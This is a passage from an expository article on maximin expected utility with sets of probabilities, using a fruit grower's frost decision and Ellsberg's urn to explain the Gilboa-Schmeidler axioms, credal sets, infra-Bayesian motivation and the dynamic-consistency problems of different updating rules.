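# Maximin decisions over sets of probabilities, and the Nirvana trick

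## Choosing without a single probability distribution

Maximin expected utility is a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are in doubt. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions instead of one. It finds the lowest average result each option could have under any distribution in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest average is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for the rule in 1989. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, have built on the rule to develop infra-Bayesianism, a larger theory for agents whose world is too complicated for them to model exactly.

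### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

The maximin rule modifies an older rule, expected utility maximisation, and uses most of the same terms. Suppose a fruit grower must decide whether to cover her trees against frost. An outcome is the joint result of her choice and the weather, and its utility is a number for how good it is. If she leaves the trees open, the utility might be 10 if no frost comes and 0 if frost kills the blossom. If she covers them, it might be 6 whatever the weather, because covering takes labour and damages some blossom.

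The expected utility of an option, written Eₚ[u], is the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities under a distribution p. If the grower puts the chance of frost at 0.2, leaving the trees open gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Covering them gives 6, so she leaves them open.

That 0.2 is her prior, the probability she assigns to frost before seeing the evidence. Now the local radio forecasts "cold". It has announced "cold" on 80% of nights that turn frosty and on 20% of other nights. To revise her prior by Bayes' rule, she divides the probability of frost and "cold" together, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, by the total probability of "cold", 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Frost now has probability 0.5, so leaving the trees open is worth only 5 and she should cover them. If the forecast had been "mild", the probability of frost would have dropped to about 0.06 and leaving the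 trees open would have been worth about 9.4.

### Credal sets and the maximin formula

A grower with thirty years of records for her valley can defend a figure like 0.2, but a grower who bought her orchard last month cannot if her neighbours' estimates range from one night in ten to one night in two. She could take the midpoint, 0.3, but nothing she knows favours it over 0.2 or 0.4. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

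One response is to keep all the candidate distributions. A credal set, C, is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents an agent's beliefs. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so that a lowest value exists. "Convex" means that it includes every weighted mixture of any two of its members. The new grower's credal set contains every distribution that gives frost a probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Hill (2018) points out in *Decision under Uncertainty* that an ordinary Bayesian is an agent whose credal set has one member, so the older theory is a special case.

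The maximin rule then reads:

max over options a of ( min over p in C of Eₚ[u(a)] )

Leaving the trees open has an expected utility of 9 if the probability of frost is 0.1 and 5 if it is 0.5, so its lowest expected utility is 5. Covering them gives 6 whatever the probability, so a grower who uses maximin covers them. A Bayesian with the same information who settled on the midpoint, 0.3, would value open trees at 7 and leave them open.

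Maximin is one of several decision rules that can be used with a credal set. Among the alternatives in Hill's survey is the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utility. With equal weights, open trees get the highest score, 7. A unanimity rule ranks one option above another only when its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set, and here it gives the grower no ranking. If the true distribution lies anywhere in C, maximin guarantees her an expected utility at least as high as the minimum she computed. But it ignores how well things might go, and whether that is reasonable depends a good deal on where the set came from.

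Guarding against the worst case is an older idea than the credal set. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of statistical decisions around the minimax rule, which is to choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so minimax over losses and maximin over utilities are the same rule. Infra-Bayesian authors often work with losses, but the cases that follow use rewards. Credal sets came largely from philosophy and statistics. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Isaac Levi, who in 1980 represented a state of belief by a set of probability functions, and to Peter Walley, whose 1991 theory of "lower previsions" became a standard foundation for reasoning with imprecise probabilities.

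### Why the corners are enough

To find the worst distribution, the grower needs to check only the two endpoints, 0.1 and 0.5, even though the interval contains infinitely many distributions.

A set of distributions and its convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it) give an option the same lowest expected utility. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, 2013) takes this fact as basic. It holds because expected utility is linear in the distribution. If p and q are mixed with weights λ and 1 − λ, the option's expected utility under the mixture is λ times its value under p plus 1 − λ times its value under q. This average is never below the smaller of the two values, so adding mixtures to a set cannot lower the minimum. The agent can also discard any distribution that is a mixture of others in the set without changing the minimum, which leaves only the extreme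 points, or corners.

A credal set over two possible states of the world has at most two corners, but over three states it can have any number. *Imprecise Probability Theory* (Antonucci, 2012) uses the example of a football match between Spain and Italy, where an expert says only that a Spanish win is more probable than a draw and a draw more probable than a loss. Allowing equal probabilities closes the set, and its corners are then a certain win, an even split between win and draw, and one third for each result. A ticket that pays 9 for a win, 3 for a draw and nothing for a loss has expected values of 9, 6 and 4 at these corners, so its lowest expected value is 4. A second ticket that pays 3 for a win, 9 for a draw and 3 for a loss has expected values of 3, 6 and 5, so its lowest is 3. Maximin therefore favours the first ticket. The certain win is the best corner for the first ticket and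 the worst for the second, so the agent cannot find a single "worst distribution" and use it for every option.

The corners also make the rule practical for a computer. Aryal and colleagues' program stores and updates only the corner points of its belief state. This takes little computation when there are few corners, but some models have many. Cozman describes a model with four yes-or-no variables, each with interval-valued probabilities, in which one reading of the independence assumptions produces more than six million corners.

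### Actions and policies

So far the grower has made one decision at one moment. With the forecast, the problem has two steps, which we can draw as a decision tree. At the root, the radio announces "cold" or "mild". The grower then covers the trees or leaves them open, and after that there is either frost or no frost. This gives eight endpoints, each with its own utility.

She can approach the tree in two ways. She can wait for the forecast and then choose an action. Or she can choose a policy in advance, a complete plan that says what she will do after each possible sequence of observations. There are four policies here, and each has an expected utility at both corners of her credal set:

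| Policy | Frost at 0.1 | Frost at 0.5 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave open | 9.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Always cover | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Cover after "cold", leave open after "mild" | 8.76 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Leave open after "cold", cover after "mild" | 6.24 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The maximin policy is to follow the forecast, with a floor of 7.

The observations in the tree come from an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation based on the actions and observations so far. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every complete history, and therefore an expected utility. The grower's ambiguity about frost is thus ambiguity about which environment she is in. The maximin formula still applies, with policies replacing options and environments replacing distributions.

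Infra-Bayesians usually restrict the agent to deterministic policies. The agent can still toss a coin, but the coin is part of the environment and may be biased or visible to somebody else. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, prefer this because a theory with built-in randomisation assumes a source of random bits that nothing else can read or tamper with.

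### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The grower's ignorance is ordinary and would shrink after a few more winters, but Kosoy and Appel had in mind a kind that is harder to reduce.

A Bayesian learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each a precise environment, and a prior over the class. Its strongest guarantees assume that the true environment is in the class and has positive prior probability. Without that assumption, evidence can make the learner's predictions worse. Suppose the world consists of two bits, and the learner gives positive probability to every combination except (1, 1). If the world is (1, 1), the learner sees that the first bit is 1 and becomes certain that the second is 0.

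A misspecified learner can also keep failing forever. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has some fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand. After n tosses with h heads, it gives the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Suppose the tosses actually come as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. After the four heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 6/9, and eight tails follow. After the next sixteen heads, it gives heads a probability of 22/33, again two thirds, and thirty-two tails follow. The learner favours the wrong side for longer in each run, even though the pattern is simple. Misspecification is not always this harmful. If heads and tails simply alternate, the same learner settles near one half, which is a tolerable summary. But the learner cannot tell from inside its hypothesis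 class which case it is in.

Diffractor and Vanessa argue that a bigger class of hypotheses would not solve the problem, because no class is big enough for an agent in the real world. A learning algorithm can use only hypotheses that it has the resources to compute, and the world takes more resources to compute than the algorithm does, since the world contains the algorithm and may also contain more complex agents. This argument does not rely on a looser version that people sometimes state, that no agent can hold a model of a world that includes itself because the model would have to be larger than the agent. The looser version is doubtful, because a program can print its own source code and a compressed description can be much smaller than the thing it describes.

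The proposal is to learn properties of the truth rather than the whole truth. Suppose an agent can establish only that every other bit in an endless sequence is 0. Its hypothesis is then the set of all distributions over sequences with that property, however complicated their behaviour at the remaining positions. This set can contain the true source of the bits even if that source is far too complex for the agent to compute. Offered even bets, a maximin agent with this hypothesis bets on 0 at the positions it knows. It declines to bet on the others because, for any such bet, it would lose under some distribution in the set.

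The guaranteed minimum holds only if the environment has the assumed property. The sets must also be informative, because the set of all environments would make the agent prepare for every conceivable disaster at once. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore hold many hypotheses, each a set of environments, and can put an ordinary prior over them. They average across hypotheses and assume the worst case only within each one.

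### Two difficulties

Maximin over sets of probabilities has two difficulties that expected utility with a single prior mostly avoids, and both are central to the decision problems in the following sections.

One problem with maximin is that an agent may reverse its plans. With a single prior, the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation, and each term depends only on what the agent does after that observation. The agent can therefore find the best policy by choosing the best action for each observation, whether it chooses before or after observing. With a credal set, the agent instead values a policy by the minimum of the whole sum across the distributions in the set. After an observation, it takes the minimum of only the term for that observation, and a different distribution may be the worst one. The plan it judged best beforehand may then seem inferior. Dynamic consistency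 is the property of never reversing plans in this way.

Suppose the fruit grower waits for the forecast and then applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in her set, which is called prior-by-prior updating. She happens to make the same choices that her policy prescribed. After "cold", the probability of frost ranges from about 0.31 to 0.8, so open trees guarantee only 2 and she covers the trees. After "mild", it ranges from about 0.03 to 0.2, so open trees guarantee 8 and she leaves them open. These choices agree with the policy because the same distribution, with a prior frost probability of 0.5, is the worst one for open trees after either forecast, but small changes to a problem can end that agreement.

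The other difficulty is that some environments predict the agent. An environment, as defined above, responds to what the agent has done, but people also respond to what they expect it to do. Aryal and colleagues mention self-driving cars whose style human drivers learn to anticipate, and users who adapt to the known behaviour of a recommendation system. In the orchard example, a fruit buyer might offer a generous contract in January to growers he expects to cover their trees on every cold night in April. If he judges growers well, the contract depends on the grower's whole policy, including what she would do on nights that may never come. Her decision tree has no branch for this dependence.

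Ambiguity alone does not connect her plan with the buyer's prediction. If she admits two environments, one with the contract and one without, the worst case is the one without it, whatever she plans. Planning to cover on cold nights then does not improve her worst case, and if she dislikes the work she will plan to skip it. The buyer foresees this and makes no offer, so her pessimism loses her a contract that she could have had by planning differently. To connect the plan with the prediction, infra-Bayesians add a fictitious best outcome, Nirvana, which the agent receives whenever a prediction about its behavior turns out false.

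## Ellsberg's urn and the axioms behind maximin

Economists took an interest in credal sets largely because of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that the agent does not know. The agent bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked people to choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow", each with a prize of $100. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the expected utility of a bet is its probability of winning. The probability of black, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

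| Bet | Probability of winning | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The credal set contains every distribution that gives 1/3 to red, b to black and 2/3 − b to yellow. Its corners are b = 0 (no black balls), which is the worst case for a bet on black, and b = 2/3 (no yellow balls), which is the worst case for a bet on "red or yellow". A maximin agent compares worst-case chances of winning, so it bets on red rather than black (1/3 against 0) and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). Most people make the same two choices.

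No single prior yields both preferences. An agent that prefers red to black must have P(red) > P(black). If it also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red).

The two choices also break the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, the choice between two options cannot depend on the states in which they pay the same. Bets on red and on black both pay 0 if the ball is yellow. Changing both payments to 1 turns the bets into "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people still wanted to keep their choices after they saw the conflict, and that Savage was one of them when Ellsberg last tested him.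 Others, including the economist Paul Samuelson, sided with the axioms.

Ellsberg's observations were informal, but Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, survey decades of experiments that support them. In one, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the proportion of red balls from 0.20 to 0.50 and found that subjects' choices conflicted with the sure-thing principle most often at 0.33. The effect shrinks considerably when subjects price each bet separately instead of comparing two bets side by side.

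Maximin yields the usual choices even if the agent rules out the more extreme urns, as long as the range for b runs from below 1/3 to above 1/3. But the rule does need probabilities. A cruder maximin that uses only payoffs ranks all four bets equally because each can pay 0.

### The theorem of 1989

The urn example shows that maximin fits one pair of choices. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives the general conditions an agent's preferences must meet for maximin to describe them.

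In their model, an option assigns a lottery with known chances to each state of the world. In the urn, the states are the three colours. A constant option gives the same lottery in every state. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives f's lottery with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α. The symbol ≿ means "at least as good as", ≻ means "better than" and ∼ means "equally good". In the axioms below, α and β lie strictly between 0 and 1.

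| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The agent can compare any two options, and its comparisons are transitive. | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h |
| Continuity | No option is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always decides the matter. | If f ≻ g ≻ h, some α and β give αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h |
| Monotonicity | An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. | If f(s) ≿ g(s) for every state s, then f ≿ g |
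| Certainty-independence | Mixing two options with the same constant option does not change their order. | For constant h: αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h exactly when f ≻ g |
| Uncertainty aversion | A mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. | If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f |
| Non-degeneracy | The agent is not indifferent between all options. | f ≻ g for some f and g |

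Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the first five axioms hold exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that

f ≿ g if and only if min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ min over p in C of Eₚ[u(g)]

The harder half of the proof constructs C from the preferences. An option can be treated as a list of utilities, one for each state, with V as the value the agent assigns to the list. Certainty-independence implies that multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies V by the same number, and that adding a constant to every utility adds that constant to V. Together with uncertainty aversion, it also implies that the value of the sum of two lists is at least the sum of their values. A function with these properties is the minimum of a family of linear functions, much as a dome is the lower envelope of the flat planes that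 touch it from above. Monotonicity makes the coefficients of each linear function nonnegative, and the rule about adding constants makes them sum to 1. Each function's coefficients therefore form a probability distribution, and C is the set of these distributions.

The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The set C is unique exactly when non-degeneracy holds, because any set fits an agent that is indifferent between all options. When it holds, two agents with different closed, convex sets always value some option differently, and this difference shows in their choices. For example, an agent whose range for b is 0 to 2/3 and one whose range is 1/6 to 1/2 agree on both of Ellsberg's choices. But the first values a bet on black at 0 and the second values it at 1/6, so only the first would swap that bet for a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of winning. This uniqueness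 assumes that the agent uses maximin, and under another rule a different set may fit the same choices.

### Where ordinary independence fails

Expected utility theory has a stronger axiom than certainty-independence. Ordinary independence requires the order of f and g to stay the same when both are mixed with any option h, constant or not. Maximin violates this axiom in Ellsberg's urn. A half-and-half mix of bets on red and yellow wins with probability ½ × 1/3 + ½ × (2/3 − b) = 1/2 − b/2, which can fall to 1/6. The same mix of bets on black and yellow wins with probability ½ × b + ½ × (2/3 − b) = 1/3, whatever b is. Under maximin, red ranks above black because its worst-case probability of winning is 1/3 and black's is 0, but the red-yellow mix ranks below the black-yellow mix, since their worst cases are 1/6 and 1/3.

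The bet on yellow hedges the bet on black, because it does well in exactly the urns where black does badly. It adds ambiguity to the bet on red, which had none. These two mixtures also correspond to Ellsberg's second pair of bets, because the one with red gives an even chance of holding "red or yellow" and the one with black gives an even chance of holding "black or yellow", with nothing otherwise.

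A constant option cannot hedge anything. Suppose h wins with probability k whatever the colour. Then

min over p in C of (½ Eₚ[f] + ½k) = ½ (min over p in C of Eₚ[f]) + ½k

The mixing halves every option's lowest value and adds the same amount to each, without changing which distribution is worst for each option. With k = 1/2, red is worth 5/12 and black 1/4, so red is still preferred. In the working-paper version of *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) add that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary option, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

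### Tossing a coin between two ambiguous bets

A maximin agent can prefer a coin toss between two bets to either bet alone, because the toss hedges. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion, and let q be the probability of drawing red. A bet on red wins with probability q and a bet on black with probability 1 − q, so each has a lowest value of 0. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, it wins with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. A maximin agent that considers every proportion possible therefore values the toss at ½ and either bet at 0. A Bayesian agent values the toss at the average of its values for the two bets, so it never prefers the toss to the better bet.

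In 1961 the statistician Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against Ellsberg. If you prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", then presumably you prefer a coin toss between your two favourites to a coin toss between the two bets you rejected. But either toss wins with probability 1/2 whatever the colour of the ball, so the two must have the same value.

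A maximin agent agrees that the tosses are equally good but rejects the "presumably" step in Raiffa's argument. Its favourites are worth 1/3 and 2/3, and a toss between them is worth their average, 1/2. The rejected bets are worth 0 and 1/3, but together they cover every colour exactly once, so a toss between them is worth 1/2, more than their average of 1/6. Raiffa's argument assumes that a coin toss can never help in this way, which is close to assuming independence.

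The coin toss weakens the case for avoiding the two-colour urn. An agent that may pick its own colour can choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives it the same chance of winning as an urn known to be half red and half black. K. R. W. Brewer replied to Raiffa in 1963 that the argument works only if the agent can pick the colour, and Ellsberg had already noted that his subjects could not choose both colour and urn.

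The hedge also depends on when the coin is tossed and who sees the result. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, the state is settled first, and chance then determines the prize. If the agent instead tosses the coin first, it is left with a single ambiguous bet, and if it evaluates that bet afresh, it will want to toss again. If someone fills the urn after seeing the result, they can leave out the colour the agent will bet on, which makes the toss worth 0. Infra-Bayesians allow for this possibility when they treat the coin as part of the environment.

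### What the set represents

So far the credal set has been a list of the urns that the agent's information allows, but the theorem doesn't require this. Gilboa and Schmeidler start from preferences and construct C so that the formula matches those preferences. They motivate the formula with a person who has too little information to form a prior, but that person's information is not part of the axioms.

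Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, include the agent's information in the model as a set P of possible distributions. The agent acts on a smaller set selected from P. In the most specific version of their theory, the agent shrinks P towards its central point, s(P), and uses the set (1 − ε){s(P)} + εP. For the three-colour urn, P lets b run from 0 to 2/3 and the centre is 1/3. With ε = 1 the agent uses all of P, and with ε = 0 it is a Bayesian who gives each colour 1/3. With ε = 1/2, b runs from 1/6 to 1/2. Ellsberg had proposed much the same rule, a weighted average of an option's expected utility under a best estimate and its lowest expected utility. His example gave the estimate a weight of one quarter, which corresponds to ε = 3/4. A bet on black is then worth 1/12 and a bet on "red or yellow" 5/12, and the usual choices follow.

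Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. An option is objectively better than another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. This leaves many pairs unranked, but the agent still has to choose. Maximin completes the ranking under two conditions. Consistency requires that whatever is objectively rational is also subjectively rational. Caution requires the agent to find a constant option at least as good as an uncertain one unless there is an objective case for the uncertain one.

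Caution is a strong axiom. If the urn may contain no black balls, nobody can prove that a bet on black is better than a lottery with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning, so a cautious agent chooses the lottery. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this. Without Caution, if both rankings still have the forms just described, the maximin set need only lie inside the set that the evidence supports. An agent could then accept that b may be anything from 0 to 2/3, act on a range of 1/6 to 1/2, and choose the bet on black over the lottery.

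Even complete knowledge of an agent's choices may not be enough to determine its beliefs. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, shows this with the same urn. Maximin with b between 1/6 and 1/2 gives every option the same value as a rule that lets b run from 0 to 2/3 and puts a weight of 3/4 on an option's lowest expected utility and 1/4 on its highest. The same choices could therefore come from a very cautious agent with a moderate range of probabilities or a less cautious agent with a wider range.

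Siniscalchi's remedy is to look for plausible priors. A prior is plausible if, over some collection of options, the agent behaves like a Bayesian with that prior and no other. In the example, the agent uses b = 1/6 to evaluate every option that pays at least as much for black as for yellow, and b = 1/2 to evaluate every option that pays at least as much for yellow as for black. These are the two plausible priors under either description. They are the probabilities that determine the agent's choices, but we can't infer from them which urns the agent thinks possible.

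The difference affects the guarantee that makes maximin attractive. An agent that uses a range of 1/6 to 1/2 for the probability of black values a bet on black at 1/6. If the urn has no black balls, the agent's real chance of winning is 0 and the guarantee fails.

### Other rules on the same urn

**Alpha-maxmin** is the Hurwicz criterion from the orchard example, with a weight of α on the lowest expected utility and 1 − α on the highest. If b runs from 0 to 2/3, black is worth (1 − α) × 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 1 − 2α/3. The usual choices follow whenever α is above 1/2. As Siniscalchi's example shows, a change in the set can offset a change in α, so α alone does not measure caution.

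Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what an option pays and the most the agent could have had. In the choice between red and black, betting on red gives a regret of 1 if the ball is black, betting on black gives a regret of 1 if it is red, and neither bet gives any regret if it is yellow. The regrets are the same in the second choice, with "red or yellow" in place of red and "black or yellow" in place of black, so the rule cannot favour both red and "black or yellow". Minimising the worst expected regret over the credal set does not favour both either. Expected regret can reach 2/3 for red and for "red or yellow", but it is always 1/3 for black and for "black or yellow", so the agent would bet on black in the first choice.

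Gilboa and colleagues use Truman Bewley's unanimity rule for objective rationality. Red beats black if b is below 1/3 and loses if b is above it, so the distributions disagree and the rule leaves the two bets unranked. The same goes for the other pair. The rule keeps ordinary independence in full, because each distribution separately respects it, but the agent often has no preference to act on.

**The smooth model.** Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005 that the agent put probabilities on the distributions, then average a curved function of the expected utilities. Machina and Siniscalchi give half the weight to the urn without black balls and half to the urn without yellow ones, and use the square root as the curved function. A bet on red scores 0.577 against 0.408 for black, and "black or yellow" scores 0.816 against 0.789 for "red or yellow". If the function were a straight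 line, the agent would be a Bayesian. The model avoids a sudden jump to the worst case, but the agent must supply weights for the distributions, and it may not be possible to infer the weights from its choices.

### The charge of pessimism

Critics have often objected that it is unreasonable to judge an option only by its worst case. For example, if 29 of the 30 red balls are removed from the urn, leaving one with the 60 unknown balls, a bet on red wins with probability 1/61. A bet on black would win with probability 30/61 if half of the unknown balls were black, but a maximin agent that allows for every composition values it at 0 and still bets on red. Ellsberg found that many people still preferred red after he removed one red ball, but he expected them to switch to black as the known odds got worse.

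Economists reply that the axioms do not force anyone to use this set. Gajdos and colleagues point out that maximin is extremely pessimistic about the urn only if C contains every composition that the information allows. An agent with ε = 1/2 values a bet on black as though at least 15 of the 60 unknown balls were black, so it prefers red only while more than 15 red balls remain. Ellsberg similarly argued that people who choose this way act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, but do not expect it. He called this conservatism and thought it sensible when the stakes are high and the estimate is poor.

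I find this reply convincing as a defence of the axioms and weaker as a description of people.

Many people prefer ambiguous bets when the chance of winning is small. Ellsberg imagined two urns, each holding 100 balls in ten colours. One had ten balls of each colour, and the other had an unknown mixture. He expected a significant number of people to choose the unknown urn when betting on a single colour, and several later experiments found similar behaviour. Maximin cannot produce this preference if the agent treats the ten colours alike.

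Shrinking the set makes the agent bolder, but it also weakens maximin's guarantee, because it leaves out distributions that the agent's information allows. Infra-Bayesians use a credal set as a hypothesis about what the environment might do, so they cannot drop a distribution merely because it makes the agent too cautious. This caution becomes a practical problem when the agent must take risks to learn.

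## Ellsberg's urn when part of the answer is revealed

Suppose somebody draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and tells the agent whether it is yellow. The agent then chooses between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". As before, 30 of the 90 balls are red, and the probability of black, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the agent's policy is just its choice between betting on red and betting on black after it hears "not yellow". Beforehand, a maximin agent plans to bet on black, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, compared with 1/3 for red. But if it then hears "not yellow" and updates prior by prior, it bets on red.

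### How the numbers change

The probability of hearing "not yellow" is 1/3 + b, so by Bayes' rule each distribution in the credal set gives

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b)

P(black | not yellow) = b / (1/3 + b)

As b grows, the probability of red falls and the probability of black rises, so the urns with the smallest and largest b give the ends of both ranges.

| | No black balls (b = 0) | Equal black and yellow (b = 1/3) | No yellow balls (b = 2/3) |
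|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing "not yellow" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chance of red after "not yellow" | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chance of black after "not yellow" | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

After the hint, red has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black has a probability between 0 and 2/3. Maximin compares the lower ends, 1/3 and 0, so the agent switches to red.

The plan to bet on black looked safe because its total probability of winning is 2/3 whatever the value of b. It wins with probability 2/3 − b through a yellow ball and b through a black one. An urn with few black balls is bad for the agent after "not yellow", but it contains many yellow balls, so the agent would usually have won without choosing a colour. Prior-by-prior updating no longer counts those wins once the agent hears "not yellow".

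Switching halves the agent's guaranteed probability of winning. An agent that always bets on red after "not yellow" wins with probability 1 − b, which is 1/3 if the urn has no yellow balls. It always wins if the urn has no black balls, but a maximin agent chose its original plan for the worst case.

Economists also call prior-by-prior updating "full Bayesian updating". Heyen lists Cesaltina Pires, writing in 2002, among those who gave it axioms for maximin preferences. Her central condition fixes a bet's value after the hint by a comparison made before it. Suppose a bet pays 1 on red, nothing on black and x on yellow. If the agent finds this bet as good as receiving x for sure before the hint, then a bet that pays 1 on red and nothing on black is worth x after "not yellow". The calculation does not use the prize that yellow would actually have paid. Here x is 1/3, since the bet's lowest expected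 value is 1/3 when yellow pays 1/3.

### Three demands that clash

The reversal comes from a conflict between three demands that each seem reasonable. It does not depend on any special feature of Bayes' rule.

- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent carries out the plan that it judged best beforehand.
- **Consequentialism**, in the economists' sense: after the hint, the agent considers only the prizes and probabilities that remain, and ignores branches that did not happen.
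- **The Ellsberg preferences:** the agent prefers red to black when yellow pays nothing, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" when yellow pays 1.

Suppose the agent learns, in both of Ellsberg's problems, that the ball is not yellow. It then faces the same choice in each, between a bet that pays 1 on red and a bet that pays 1 on black, so consequentialism requires it to choose the same colour in both. But it planned to bet on red when yellow pays nothing and on black when yellow pays 1, so it must break one of its plans.

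*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives this argument for an urn of 120 balls. The argument doesn't rely on a formula for updating, so it applies to any formula that makes the updated beliefs depend only on the hint.

Becoming indifferent between red and black after the hint would let an agent follow either plan, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that this fails once a third option is added. In the 90-ball urn, suppose this option pays 0.6 on red or black, and the same as the other bets on yellow. Adding it changes neither plan. Before the hint, it is worth 0.2 when yellow pays nothing, less than the 1/3 for red, and 0.6 when yellow pays 1, less than the 2/3 for "black or yellow". After "not yellow", it pays 0.6 for certain, so to keep both plans the agent must value red at 0.6 or more in one problem and black at 0.6 or more in the other. No single credal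 set allows this, because the probabilities of red and black then add up to 1.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, calls the clash a folk theorem and takes his title from it. Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together amount to Savage's sure-thing principle, which the Ellsberg preferences violate. A theorist can keep any two of the three demands in full, or some of each. The argument assumes that the agent judges a plan only by the prize it yields for each colour, regardless of when the hint arrives. Siniscalchi accepts this assumption but points out that it is substantive.

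### Keeping only the most likely urns

Another way to update is by maximum likelihood, which *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) studies. The agent keeps only the distributions that gave the highest probability to what it observed and applies Bayes' rule to those. The probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + b, which is highest at b = 2/3, so only the urn without yellow balls remains. Black now has probability 2/3 and red 1/3, so the agent bets on black, as it planned.

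The rule fails in Ellsberg's other problem, where yellow pays nothing. The agent plans to bet on red, but after learning "not yellow" it again keeps only the distribution with b = 2/3 and switches to black.

Under maximum likelihood, the agent also draws a very strong conclusion from a single ball. It discards an urn with one yellow ball, where "not yellow" has probability 89/90, because the probability is 1 in an urn with none. A milder rule could keep every urn in which b is at least some cutoff c. The lowest probability of red would then stay at 1/3, and the lowest probability of black would be c/(1/3 + c), which is above 1/3 whenever c is above 1/6. The agent would therefore bet on red in both problems if c is below 1/6 and on black in both if c is above 1/6, so it would break one of its plans either way.

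The more recent *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* uses maximum likelihood differently. Before any news, the agent chooses using a single benchmark prior. When news arrives, it moves to another prior from a set of plausible ones, keeping its behaviour as consistent as possible. This can describe many common errors in reasoning about probability, but it does not solve the urn problem, because an agent with one prior has no Ellsberg preferences to preserve.

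### Making the set rectangular

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) keeps both dynamic consistency and consequentialism by restricting the credal set. The theory, published in 2003, became the most popular of these approaches in applied economics.

Rectangularity is a condition on how the agent's beliefs at different steps fit together. At the first step, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. At the next, the probability of red given "not yellow" also ranges from 1/3 to 1. In the original credal set, each value of b determines both probabilities, and the higher the first is, the lower the second. A rectangular set contains every combination of the two. Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent who uses maximin at every step is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior.

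An agent whose set is not rectangular can add the missing combinations to get the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. P(red) is the probability of "not yellow" times the probability of red after "not yellow", so in the hull it ranges from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1 × 1 = 1.

| Bet | Lowest value, original set | Lowest value, rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
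| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

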